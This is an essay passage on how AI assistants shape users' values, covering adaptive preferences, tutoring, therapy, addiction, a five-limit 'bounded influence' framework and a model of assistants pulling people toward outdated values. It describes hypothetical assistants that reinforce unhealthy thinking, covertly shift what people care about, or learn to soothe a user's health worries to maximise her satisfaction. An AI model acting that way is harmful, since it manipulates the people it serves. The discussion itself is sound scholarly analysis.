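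Adaptive preferences, wants that people have adjusted to fit the few options open to them, make it harder to trust the values a person starts with. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they accept and how readily they obey or stand up for themselves. If Anna had never been able to afford good care, she might expect to be ill at eighty and not mind much. An assistant that faithfully served those values would help keep her expectations low. But adjusting to limits can also be wise, as when a runner with bad knees learns to love swimming.

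### Education, therapy and addiction

People already accept a great deal of deliberate influence over values, and any account of legitimacy has to fit those cases.

Education is difficult for Ammann's test because children don't choose to go to school and can't leave. Schools still try to teach fairness, tolerance and self-control, and many people think they should. Perhaps the test should be whether pupils end up better able to question what they have learnt, including the school's values. That would permit an AI tutor that gives a child a love of reading, but not one that makes the child dependent on its approval. The constrained objective would forbid both, unless the child would have changed in the same way without the AI.

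Therapy is a more acceptable way to change someone's values, since most clients ask for help, have some idea of what they want to change and can stop going. But an AI that serves a person's initial values makes a bad therapist. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start. If he approves of unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them later. Clients also have to be able to stop in practice, and someone who has come to rely on a chatbot every night may not be.

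Addiction is the hardest case for the idea that people should be able to change course. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would ignore a request she made because she expected this moment. Ammann's test supports both sides, because Alice freely chose to limit her own choices. The assistant could make her wait a day before lifting the restriction, which would at least distinguish a craving from a considered change of mind.

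Bioethicists have a stricter standard for more serious cases. Kanwal and Tran report that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those that come from coercion or illness. This distinction could justify intervening when someone has lost the ability to make decisions about a drug, but not when Alice, a competent adult, wants a burger.

Training could also end her dilemma in a worse way. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She might never ask the assistant to hide anything or lie to her, but she would end up ordering fast food regularly and feeling content.

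### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably affect what people want, so designers should manage that influence openly. They also reject the idea that a person has one set of preferences at a time, because short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and broad values can conflict. Anna's wish to avoid a tablet today, for example, might conflict with her wish to be active at eighty.

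In their framework the AI still tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within five limits:

| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI shouldn't create lasting conflict between the layers of a person's preferences |
| Reflective endorsement | The person at the end should not regret how things went |
| Bounded influence | Preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been |
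| Epistemic integrity | The person's factual errors should not grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open |

The limits partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as final ratings, because Bob has no regrets once he is converted. Epistemic integrity would probably prevent his conversion, which depends on false beliefs. It wouldn't protect Anna if her assistant changed what she cares about without telling her anything untrue, so she would have to rely mainly on bounded influence.

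To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy. They limit both the distance between the two at every moment and the sum of those distances over time. Suppose Anna's concern for her later years would stay at 8 on a ten-point scale without the assistant, and the assistant lowers it by 0.1 every month. Over a year, the monthly distances rise from 0.1 to 1.2 and add up to 7.8. A limit of 1 on the distance at any moment would stop this in the eleventh month.

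The formula has two gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each moment to control the speed of change, but it applies to the distance from the baseline, so a sudden drop of 0.9 in the first month would pass. The formula also compares averages, so a policy that was equally likely to push someone far in either direction could leave the average unchanged and appear to have no influence. Designers could fix both gaps by measuring the change from one month to the next and comparing the whole range of likely outcomes. Measuring what Anna values would be much harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of measures, baseline and limits to future work.

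An assistant that keeps serving someone's past values could cause a different problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, models people whose circumstances keep changing, along with the values that serve them best. Each person adapts to the circumstances at a rate w. Each person's AI assistant updates its estimate of their values at a rate λ and pulls them towards that estimate with strength α. The estimate is always slightly out of date, so the assistant pulls the person back towards their past values.

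If the best values move at a steady speed v, and we ignore social influence and random variation, everyone eventually moves at that speed but some way behind. The assistant's picture trails the person by v/λ, so the assistant holds the person back by αv/λ at each step. The circumstances pull the person forward by w times their own lag. For the person to keep moving at speed v, the forward pull must exceed the backward one by v, which gives

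lag = v × (1 + α/λ) / w

With the paper's usual values of 0.002 for v and 0.05 for w, the results are:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Person's lag |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

A strong pull is much less harmful if the assistant learns quickly. But people might not notice when it learns slowly, because the gap between them and their assistant is v/λ however strongly it pulls. In the model, people decide how much to use the assistant by looking at that gap, so they can go on trusting it while both fall behind. After one large simulated shock, people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones stayed poorly adapted and kept using them.

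Much of this follows from how the model works. Its assistant can only pull people towards their past, and never teaches them or helps them adapt. In the model, the best values to have are also the ones that fit current conditions. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that slowed people's adjustment would be doing them a service. The researchers acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, but such resistance would still be a failure by their measure of success.

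The two proposals can lead to opposite recommendations. Under bounded influence, the AI should keep people close to where they would have been without it, while under the DeepMind model it should avoid holding them in place. The conflict is sharpest when a person's existing path is harmful. Kanwal and Tran admit that using no intervention as the baseline works badly for addiction, discrimination and violence, where someone may need outside influence to regain control of their life.

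Suppose a man's desire to gamble would stay at 9 out of 10 if nobody intervened. An AI that helped him lower it to 2 would move him 7 points from that baseline, while a betting app that raised it to 10 would move him only 1. A limit of 3 points would allow the app and forbid the AI's help, because the formula measures how far someone has moved but not in which direction.

A developer could choose a different baseline, such as the care of a good addiction clinic, much as Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing educational AI to a human tutor. The limit would then permit the treatment. But somebody would first have to decide that losing the desire to gamble counts as recovery, and a man who enjoys gambling and can afford it might disagree.
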